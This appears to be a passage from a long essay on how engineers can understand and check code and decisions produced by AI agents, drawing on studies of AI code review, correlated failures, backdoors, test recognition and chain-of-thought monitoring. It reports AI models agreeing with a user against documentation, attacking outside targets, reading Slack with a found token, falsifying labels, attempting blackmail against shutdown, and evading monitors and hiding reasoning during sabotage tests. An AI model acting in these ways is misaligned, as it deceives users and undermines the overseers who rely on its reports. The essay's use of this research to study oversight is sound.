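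The way a person asks can affect the answer. In *Low-Cost Assays*, a simulated user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Over six replies, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user every time without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code and three other configurations never did. "How does the site count days?" is therefore a better question than "The site counts midnights, doesn't it?"

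An explanation that a model writes before the code is a plan, and the model may not carry it out. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models that wrote their reasoning and then a C++ function. For a function meant to validate a web page, the reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, but the code contained only comments and `return true`. When the researchers asked for secure code, half the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check contained none that an automatic text search could recognise. Without that request, the figure was two-thirds. Nobody verified this measure by hand, and the models are small enough to run on a laptop and far weaker than the agents most companies use, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. A reader can still mistake a stronger agent's plan for a description of the finished code.

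Even an accurate explanation may not help the reader judge the code, as Kaufman's experiment with assertions found.

### How well automated review finds faults

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a service in which several agents look for bugs in a pull request, check each other's findings and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. A person still has to approve the change. When Anthropic began using the service on nearly all its own pull requests, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Its engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% received findings, 7.5 on average.

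Anthropic sells the service and reported these figures itself. The reviewers seem to produce many comments, few of which engineers mark as wrong. But an engineer may ignore a doubtful comment without marking it, and a correct comment may be trivial. The figures also omit the share of faults that the reviewers miss. If the code had 100 faults and the reviewers correctly reported ten and nothing else, none of their findings would be incorrect, but they would have missed 90 faults.

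Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the closest figure to a detection rate, though it is also self-reported. The company looked back at the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on its chat website, claude.ai, and concluded that an AI reviewer checking each change would have stopped about a third of them from reaching customers. That would be a substantial gain, because those bugs had already got past the checks in use at the time. The reviewers might well catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. But about two-thirds of the incident bugs would still have reached customers, and a warning prevents an incident only if the engineer acts on it. To judge the reviewers, a team would also need to know how many other warnings they gave on the same changes.

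In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) guesses that code that fails in production often looks fine in the pull request. He helps build a coding tool and supports reading less code, so he has no obvious reason to play down automated review. His guess fits the shop's one-line fix, where a reviewer is most likely to miss faults in the configuration and the date library, which the pull request doesn't show.

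Yang and colleagues ran a test with a known set of answers, though on work reports instead of code. They gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the log of the agent's work and compared its findings with their own labels:

| Instruction to the model | Share of bad claims it found | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims | 60% | 79% |
| Guided by the researchers' list of common errors to check each claim against the log | 87% | 91% |

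The researchers built the better checker themselves and warn that their labels may share some of its errors. But the difference suggests that teams will get more from an AI reviewer if they tell it what to check than if they ask it to "look for problems".

A reviewer also needs to know what the code is for. In an article for O'Reilly, a programmer who promotes his own review tool gives the example of a page that lets any logged-in user delete anyone else's data. The code is tidy and safe in every other respect, and nothing in it shows that only administrators should delete data. His tool had more success when it started from requirements. From years of complaints about Gson, a popular Java library for reading data, it inferred that users expected the library to reject duplicate entries. It then found that Gson allowed a duplicate if the first value was empty, and Google accepted the fix.

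The article's claim that no AI reviewer can find this kind of fault from the code alone is too strong. A model trained on thousands of online shops might well flag a page that refunds anyone who types in an order number. It is less likely to flag code that breaks a shop's unusual policy, unless someone has given it that policy.

### Why two reviewers can miss the same fault

If one AI reviewer misses too much, a team can add another. How much this helps depends on how often the second reviewer misses the faults that the first one missed:

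$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults get past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second catches nothing the first missed, and 20% get past both.

Reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose 80% of faults are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of those. The other 20% are hard, and each reviewer misses 80% of them. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 20%:

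$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.20$$

But even if chance alone decides which faults of each kind a reviewer misses, the share that both miss is

$$0.8 \times 0.05^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.13$$

The second reviewer has reduced the missed faults from 20% to 13%, not to 4%, and nearly all the remaining ones are hard.

Butler and Finelli's case against assuming independence cited a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats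 it with AI.

Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When those 48 programs were run on a million more inputs, 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

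The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, but the smallest one is only about as wide as the distance between the outer two points. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Combining the programs in threes and taking the majority answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. No trio failed more than 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. The researchers conclude that the technique is useful even without independence.

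In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A majority vote among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

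Both studies measured mistakes in writing code, and mistakes in reviewing it may overlap more or less than those do. Review has an advantage over voting, because a single reviewer's objection can expose a fault the others missed. Still, the studies give some reason to choose a reviewer that runs on a different model from the agent that wrote the code. This won't help if both agents misread the specification in the same way.

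### Checking an account without reading everything

The engineer can check some of what an agent tells him more cheaply than he can read the code. Yang and colleagues recommend questions for each kind of claim, which he could apply to the returns page like this:

| The agent's statement | What the engineer can check |
|---|---|
| "The task is done" | Which required cases someone tried, such as day thirty in the country with a fourteen-day limit |
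| "All tests pass" | The full output, including skipped tests, and whether the agent edited the code afterwards |
| "The fix is live" | Whether the version now running contains the change |
| "The site refused the return because the parcel came late at night" | Two test orders that differ only in the hour of delivery |

Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on the claims that decide whether to accept, merge or deploy a change. They also want agents to state the limits of their checks. In one case, an agent tested a plugin (an add-on) with a stand-in for the main program and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung when the user tried it. A better report would have said that the plugin started with the stand-in and that nobody had tried it with the real program.

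The engineer can look for changes that the agent left out of its summary by checking the list of files it edited. If the summary covers only the deadline for returns but the list includes the file that sends refunds, he can ask why and read that part himself. When he asks how something works, he can also ask for the lines of code that show it. He can open `days_since_delivery` and see in a minute whether it counts midnights, although he may still need to check that the returns page uses that function.

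For a reported fault, he can ask the reviewer to write a test that fails because of it, which is how the O'Reilly author's tool confirmed the Gson bug. No such test can confirm that a review with no findings is right, but he can measure how often the reviewer misses bugs by putting old ones back into a copy of the code and counting how many it reports. Before paying for a second reviewer, he should check how many of the bugs missed by the first it finds. The results will probably overstate how well the reviewers do, because the shop's old bugs are all ones that somebody eventually noticed.

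## Systems whose behaviour comes from a trained model

An engineer who doubts what an agent tells him about `days_since_delivery` can open the function and look. He can't do that when a trained model makes the decision. Suppose the online shop adds a customer-service agent, a language model that answers messages and can issue refunds. The program around the model could be this short:

```python
def answer(message, order):
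    reply = model(POLICY, order, message)
    log(order, message, reply)
    if 0 < reply.refund <= min(order.paid, 100):
        pay_back(order, reply.refund)
    return reply.text
```

`POLICY` is a page of English instructions, such as "refund customers whose goods arrive damaged". The program sends it to the model with the order and the customer's message, and the model returns some text and an amount to refund. The engineer learns from these lines that the program logs every exchange and limits each refund to £100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is lower. He may also notice that the limit mistakenly applies to each message, so a customer who paid £80 and asks five times could receive £400.

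But he can't tell from the code whether a customer with a chipped vase will get her money back. To produce an answer, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, which combine them with billions of stored numbers called *weights*. The last layer gives a score to every word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A training program, not a person, set the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the model's output improved. The weights are part of the implementation, but even someone who has the whole file can't tell from reading them how the model arrives at its answers.

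Suppose the engineer corrects the limit and makes customers log in. The code and the model then settle different things:

| | What the code fixes | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can refund only the logged-in customer's order | Whether the customer's reason is good enough |
| Limits | Refunds on one order never exceed £100 or the price paid | How much to pay, up to that limit |
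| Logs | The program records every message and refund | What reason the agent gives, if any |

The instructions in `POLICY` influence the model's decisions but don't determine them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Such an instruction is well worth writing, but it is less reliable than code such as a `min` function, which is expected to work every time.

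A limit in the code works only if the agent has no way around it. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A refund agent that could run commands on the shop's servers might reach the payment system without going through `answer`.

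### Predicting the agent from its goals

People who work with such an agent soon learn to predict it much as they would a colleague. In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance* and contrasted it with two other ways of predicting a system. Someone taking the *physical stance* works from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes the system will do what its makers built it to do, as when she expects an alarm clock to ring at seven. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then expects it to act accordingly.

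Dennett's main example was the chess computer. The best ones were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so a human opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the machine to play it. The shop's engineer can predict the agent's behaviour in the same way. If a customer sends a photograph of a vase in pieces, the engineer can assume that the agent believes the vase is broken and wants to follow the policy. He will then expect it to give a refund, and he will probably be right.

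Predicting a system's behaviour from its beliefs and goals works well when the system is good at its job, its goal is clear and one action is plainly best. It gives less guidance on how much compensation the agent will offer for a late parcel, because several amounts would be reasonable. It can fail completely on strange inputs. For example, attackers can write text that looks like gibberish to people but makes a language model misbehave, and nobody could predict that from a sensible list of beliefs and goals.

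Successful predictions don't reveal the mechanism. Two chess programs may choose the same move even though one searches millions of positions and the other relies on patterns from past games. One refund agent may respond to the damage and another to how upset the customer sounds. People with broken vases usually sound upset, so "it wants to compensate people for damage" usually predicts what both agents do. It fails for the second agent when a calm customer reports real damage or an angry fraudster invents some.

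Dennett would not have seen this as an objection, because he held that beliefs are real but that people can discern them only by adopting this strategy and seeing whether it works. An engineer can accept that account of belief and still need to know what happens to calm customers. The engineer could find out by sending two messages that differ only in tone, provided the agent treats test messages like real ones.

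### Models that recognise tests

A language model can recognise a test without special software like Volkswagen's. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original conversations.

Astra also behaved better in this simulation, with 34 flags for serious misbehaviour against Sol's 73. To check whether Astra improved only because it recognised the test, OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned an evaluation. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags on the remaining tasks. This check is useful, but it can only exclude cases where a model wrote down its suspicion.

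Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, where Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, far less often than Sol, which had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

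Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it realised they weren't real, the 60 attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. The institute hadn't determined whether this was the case and was running further experiments.

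The shop's tests will be more informative with real past conversations than with a customer called Test Person and order `TEST-30`. The 3/*n* bound may not hold if the model can distinguish tests from real use, even if the engineer can't.

### What querying cannot establish

Some hidden behaviour would escape even a tester whose questions looked entirely natural. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a *backdoor*. With a secret key, it can change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, and reverse the decision:

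$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

Here *x* is the original application, *x′* is the slightly changed one, and *h̃* is the altered model, which gives 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The company could sell this service to applicants the bank would otherwise turn down.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can do this to any such model. Without the key, an investigator who can put as many questions as she likes to both the original and the altered version still has no feasible way to find even one application on which they differ, so more testing would not help the bank. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, and finding such an application would require a computation that cryptographers believe no practical computer can perform.

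Access to the weights doesn't always help either. For certain simple training methods, the researchers proved that an investigator with the weights and the training data still couldn't tell an altered model from an unaltered one. They didn't prove this for large language models. Their results also concern a trainer who sets out to deceive, so they don't show that any commercial model contains a backdoor or that ordinary flaws are equally hard to find. If the shop's model did contain a backdoor, the limit in the code would still apply, so a customer who knew the secret wording could get at most £100 per order.

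*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about ordinary flaws. It compares an auditor who can only query a model to someone who has to evaluate software without reading or modifying its source code. The auditor can't try every possible input, so her conclusions depend on which ones she thinks of. She can't examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. If she asks the model to explain a decision, the explanation may not match how the model made it. A developer who knows her tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

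The paper describes two further kinds of access. With *white-box* access, an auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal activity, use them to find inputs that cause harmful behaviour, and retrain the model to check for hidden dangerous abilities. With *outside-the-box* access, she can see the training data, documentation and internal test results. For example, if the shop's agent had learned from the past decisions of one unusually lenient employee, she might discover the reason for its refunds sooner from its training records than from thousands of queries.

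Developers have argued the opposite. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 claim, made while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Google had a point about source code, since the `answer` function reveals so little, but that point doesn't extend to weights and training records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for queries, treating them as the minimum for an informative audit because they show how the actual system behaves. It also examines when an auditor needs more. The two papers are mostly compatible, since Casper and colleagues object only to audits that rely on queries alone.

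Outside auditors have gained some access since early 2024, when, as far as the public knew, they could mainly query the leading models and read limited documentation. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning for two of the three days. The AI Security Institute also saw Astra's raw reasoning. But Apollo had not had the same access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model.

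### Looking inside the model

Access to every number in a system doesn't guarantee understanding. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of brain research on a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers already understood the chip completely. The study used a full map of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

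In one experiment, researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were essential to only one game, such as Donkey Kong, because they performed simple operations, such as part of an addition, that mattered in that game and not in the others. Disabling one of these transistors did cause the game to fail, but calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would misdescribe what it does.

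Jonas and Kording recommend trying such methods first on systems whose workings people already know. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarised in July. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, lists words that a model is inclined to say at a given moment, whether or not it goes on to say them. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change in the model's internal numbers *h* would affect the final layer, and averages the result over a thousand texts:

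$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here *t* is a position in the text and *t′* is the same position or a later one. Multiplying the model's current numbers at that layer by *J* estimates their usual effect on what the model will output. The model's last step then turns that estimate into a ranked list of words.

The researchers tried the lens on models that others had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked it for an ordinary function to validate credit-card numbers, its list included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as it began to reply, while a normal model's list had words such as "code" and "request". Another had learned to exploit known biases in the system that graded it. Its list included "reward" and "bias" even for unrelated questions, such as 17 times 23.

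They also used the lens to study test recognition. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its list early on. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for these and similar words, the model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. By the 3/*n* rule, 180 clean runs would have put the failure rate below about 1.7%, but after the change it was 7%.

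This is good evidence that test recognition contributed to the model's good behaviour, but not that it was the only reason, since the model still refused in most runs and often gave ethical grounds. Suppressing a pattern, like disabling a transistor, may also have side effects. When Claude Opus 4.6 was inventing a software bug in another test, "fake" also appeared in its list, so suppressing that pattern might affect how a model thinks about dishonesty in general as well as whether it recognises a test.

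The lens has other limits. It can name only concepts that correspond to single entries in the model's vocabulary, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It doesn't show how the listed concepts relate, so if "refund" and "angry" appear together, a reader can't tell whether the anger caused the refund. The lens might also miss a well-practised bad habit, because models can carry out automatic processing without using the patterns it detects. Outsiders can try the method if a model's weights are public, but a shop that rents its model over the internet usually can't. Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

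### Reading what a model writes before it acts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can read this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. It may be the closest thing the shop has to an explanation drawn from the agent's own working. According to Gizmodo, a group of researchers that included several from OpenAI described this check in a 2025 paper as valuable but "fragile".

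OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the check had become weaker. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. This was partly true even when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything, mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. In one set of health questions, the researchers introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave other grounds for them. Its final answers did mention the change more often than Sol's did. A refund agent might similarly respond to a customer's anger but write in its reasoning only that the vase was broken.

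Other tests measured whether Astra could follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, when researchers told Astra to think about anything except the question, its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it still answered correctly.

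OpenAI also told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly during ordinary coding work. Astra evaded monitors given only its reasoning much more often than Sol did. A sensitive monitor given both its reasoning and its actions caught almost all of the sabotage, though Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from raising its most urgent alarm. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to tasks it can do without much written reasoning. However, the tasks it can do this way are getting more difficult. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task Astra can manage with no written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

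OpenAI stresses that it had asked for most of the evasion it saw, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. But it concludes that auditors need to do more than read a model's reasoning, and it is investigating ways to monitor internal activity. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts also worry about Astra's design, a *looped Transformer*, which can pass its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. They fear that other companies will copy and extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but that doesn't address the experts' concern about later models.

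If the shop's agent pays a stranger, the log will record the payment, whatever the agent wrote beforehand. OpenAI likewise expects monitors to catch highly destructive acts from a model's actions alone. An agent that rejects slightly too many valid claims will be harder to notice, because each refusal on its own could be an honest mistake.

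## What developers understand of code an agent wrote for them

The engineer can't read the weights of the shop's refund agent to learn how it decides, but he can read the ordinary code around it. If a coding agent wrote that code and the tests passed, he may never open it. He still knows something about it, because he asked for it, watched the agent write it and perhaps skimmed the changes. Several experiments have measured how much developers learn this way, and how much more they learn by writing the code themselves.

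### Code that people wrote or generated themselves

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board with two moves per turn. Half the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the page themselves. After at most 50 minutes, all the students answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code from memory, though some questions included short extracts. They then had 20 minutes to add three unannounced features, including a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

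The agent's users built better pages in less time, but they scored much lower on the questions. The gap was larger than 0.8 standard deviations (p < 0.002). If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.8 means about four in five chatbot users outscored the average agent user. Agent users were only slightly better at adding the new features, although they started from better pages. When the researchers adjusted for how well each student's first page worked, agent users did worse at this task.

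Each question required students to pick out the functions in their code, say which of two equivalent extracts was theirs, explain what an extract was for, or predict how the page would behave if the extract changed. Agent users did worse on every type except prediction. That exception matters because predicting the effect of a change is the best test of understanding, whereas a student who forgets a function's name can look it up in seconds. But each student got at most three prediction questions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Agent users' poorer explanations of what their own code was for are also harder to attribute to poor memory.

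The participants were students working on one small game, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model. A language model also wrote the questions and graded the pages, though the researchers checked its work and found no major problems.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared each person's understanding of different pieces of code. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with the help of a chat model. For a third method, they only read the description. The three tasks were to trim a line break, work out grades and calculate invoices. The researchers then planted small faults in all three pieces of code, including a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them by reading:

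| | Wrote it by hand | Produced it with the model | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, from a statistical model | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Participants found 11% more faults in code they had written by hand than in code they had generated, and took 20% less time. The researchers tested statistical significance only for the combined measure in the last row, time per fault, which was 21.7% lower for hand-written code than for generated code. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.043), with a confidence interval from about 1% to 38%. The difference between generated and unseen code was much clearer (p < 0.001), so people who had used the model still knew their code far better than a stranger would.

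Memory accounts for some of the advantage of writing by hand. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the faults they found in hand-written methods, but only 34.3% of those they found in generated methods. Someone who remembers typing `<=` can notice a `<` without working out what the line does. This memory probably fades within weeks, but the researchers tested everyone in the same session.

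Participants took about 14.5 minutes to produce the code with the model and nearly 25 minutes without it. With the model, they also spent thirty seconds longer looking for faults and missed more of them. A missed fault in an invoice calculator could easily waste more than the roughly ten minutes saved. Participants used a chat window, and people who use an agent that edits files may see even less of the code.

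### New libraries and existing systems

To judge an agent's code, an engineer may also need to understand the libraries it uses. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 mostly junior developers who were new to Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers wrote two small features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. All of them knew they would take a quiz afterward without AI.

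In Anthropic's study, developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who didn't averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the second group's score, though Anthropic describes it as 17%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. Developers without AI had run into more errors, and Anthropic suggests that fixing them taught those developers to debug. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. But the quiz measured how well people had learned Trio a few minutes earlier, not how well they understood a system they were responsible for.

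Experiments with existing programs have had mixed results. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to a 3,818-line web application, the first without GitHub Copilot and the second with it. With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2, and finished the first part of the job in half the time. Their scores on questions about the application were 7.9 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.3 with it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.59).

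With only 15 participants, the study can't show that Copilot made no difference to understanding. All of them also used Copilot second, after up to half an hour of work on the same application. That practice should have raised their later scores, so it may have hidden some harm from Copilot.

In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add two features to a shopping site with nearly 250 files. The students first added customer registration, using either ChatGPT or only ordinary web searches, and then added a login feature with no outside help. After each task, they sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered detailed questions. According to a summary by Oertel and colleagues, there was no major difference in comprehension between the two groups.

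Individual students differed widely, which the averages don't show. Alakmeh and colleagues describe some students as self-sufficient. Others planned the change themselves but relied on AI to carry it out. A third group let the AI direct the work. They worked quickly with ChatGPT but understood little and struggled without it. The researchers derived these types partly from the students' performance and questionnaires, so the types would probably differ in comprehension whatever the cause. The study therefore can't show that relying on AI caused the poor understanding.

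The study in *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) came closest to professional work. The researchers watched ten experienced developers use an agent for up to two and a quarter hours to extend an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. The developers had to complete up to six tasks with 136 automatic tests. In interviews, they explained their process and how their solution worked, and the researchers scored their answers for the first two tasks out of 14.

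One developer's code passed 112 tests, but the developer scored 0 for understanding and told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files". Another developer's code passed 31 tests, but that developer scored 10. Among the other eight, those who made above-average progress also gave above-average explanations. The study had no group without AI and no tests of statistical significance. It shows that an experienced developer can produce mostly working code without being able to explain it, but not how often this happens.

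### Habits that went with better understanding

People who used the same tool often ended up with very different levels of understanding. Anthropic sorted most of the AI users in the Trio experiment by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
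| Asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Left the whole task to the AI | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then gradually left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and the highest score comes from two people. But the twelve developers who used AI to help them understand did about as well as those who had no AI.

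In other studies, people who looked at the code again after changing it tended to understand it better. Qiao and colleagues found that the students using Copilot who scored higher on comprehension switched from writing code to viewing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's replies, while the rest spent 24%. Balepur and colleagues found that students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who had changes accepted automatically averaged 62%. Both groups scored below the average of the students who had written their own code. Agent users also understood their code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments.

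In Oertel's experiment, the participants who understood least tended to paste the task description into the chat and keep most of the code the model wrote. Participants who rated themselves more skilled at using language models also took longer to find faults, so experience with these tools doesn't seem to solve the problem.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, asking the agent to check its own work more often did not go with a better understanding of that work. The five developers who explained their work best asked for such checks in 15% of their prompts, compared with 22% for the other five. Those who explained it best also spent more of the session watching the agent work, about 27% compared with about 11%.

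Four of those five were also in the top half of the group for tests passed, yet they had source files open for only 1.5% of the session. This is weak evidence that experienced developers can understand a change without reading the code, because the 1.5% excludes time spent watching the agent and reviewing its edits, and the developers could see code during both. In addition, six of the 14 points were for describing how the work had gone, which someone could do well without knowing much about the code.

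None of the researchers assigned these habits at random, so people who already knew more may have worked more carefully. The students who accepted changes file by file had scored higher on Balepur's web programming quiz before they began. To measure how much the habit itself helps, researchers would have to tell a random half of a group to review each file.

### What the experiments leave untested

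Most of the programs in these experiments were small. Even the 67,000 lines in *Beyond the Prompt* are far fewer than the half a million that Claude translated for Bun. People can come to understand a small program quickly. Oertel's participants took about four minutes to find two-thirds of the faults in code they had never seen. In a large system, the cause of a fault may be in a file that nobody thinks to open. Three of Oertel's participants saw little difference between their own code and generated code on short tasks, but expected a larger difference on bigger ones.

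No experiment like these has yet followed professional teams for months. The participants worked alone for a few hours at most, and the researchers tested them soon afterwards. Over time, the gap in understanding between engineers who write code and those who generate it may shrink, because after six months an engineer who wrote `days_since_delivery` by hand may remember little more about it than one who generated it. The gap may also grow, because a team that never reads its code may understand it less with every change, and each misunderstanding may make the next change harder. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show which effect is larger.

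Participants in the studies also had no good specification to use in place of the code, and most of the questions were about the code itself. A poor score therefore doesn't show that someone who understands the specification and the test results is unfit to run the system. Researchers could test this by giving one group the source code and another a specification and test records, then asking both to predict what happens in unusual cases, explain failures and plan changes. The second group might do better at predicting how the shop treats a late parcel if the specification covers it, but worse at explaining why a particular return failed.

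### Working code as a sign of understanding

The developer who passed 112 tests illustrates an argument by Diomidis Spinellis (2026) in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. A programmer working without AI has to understand unfamiliar code to make a substantial change to it. Spinellis calls this requirement a built-in "control gate". When an agent writes the change and it passes the automatic checks, a person can approve it without understanding it. Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding, which people do badly. In research he cites, people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as can openers and photocopiers. He adds that AI-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong, and that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

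Balepur and colleagues found some support for the claim about the missing gate. Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better pages. Among those who used the agent, beginners' pages worked as well as those of more skilled students, but the beginners still understood their pages less. A manager could not have told from the pages alone who could repair them.

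Programmers were copying solutions from websites without understanding them long before they had agents, so understanding was never a strict requirement. People in these experiments were also more aware of what they didn't understand than Spinellis's argument suggests. Agent users in Balepur's experiment rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users rated theirs. In Oertel's experiment, participants rated their understanding of a solution on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per fault. However, these people had just helped to produce the code they were judging, and reviewers of someone else's work may be worse judges. The programmers who assessed AI-written assertions in Kaufman's experiment were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

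People who knew they didn't understand the code often still didn't study it. The students still preferred the agent because it was fast and easy to use. Ten of Oertel's participants admitted checking generated code only superficially, and one summed up the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". A company that rewards engineers for merged changes gives them little reason to check more carefully.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

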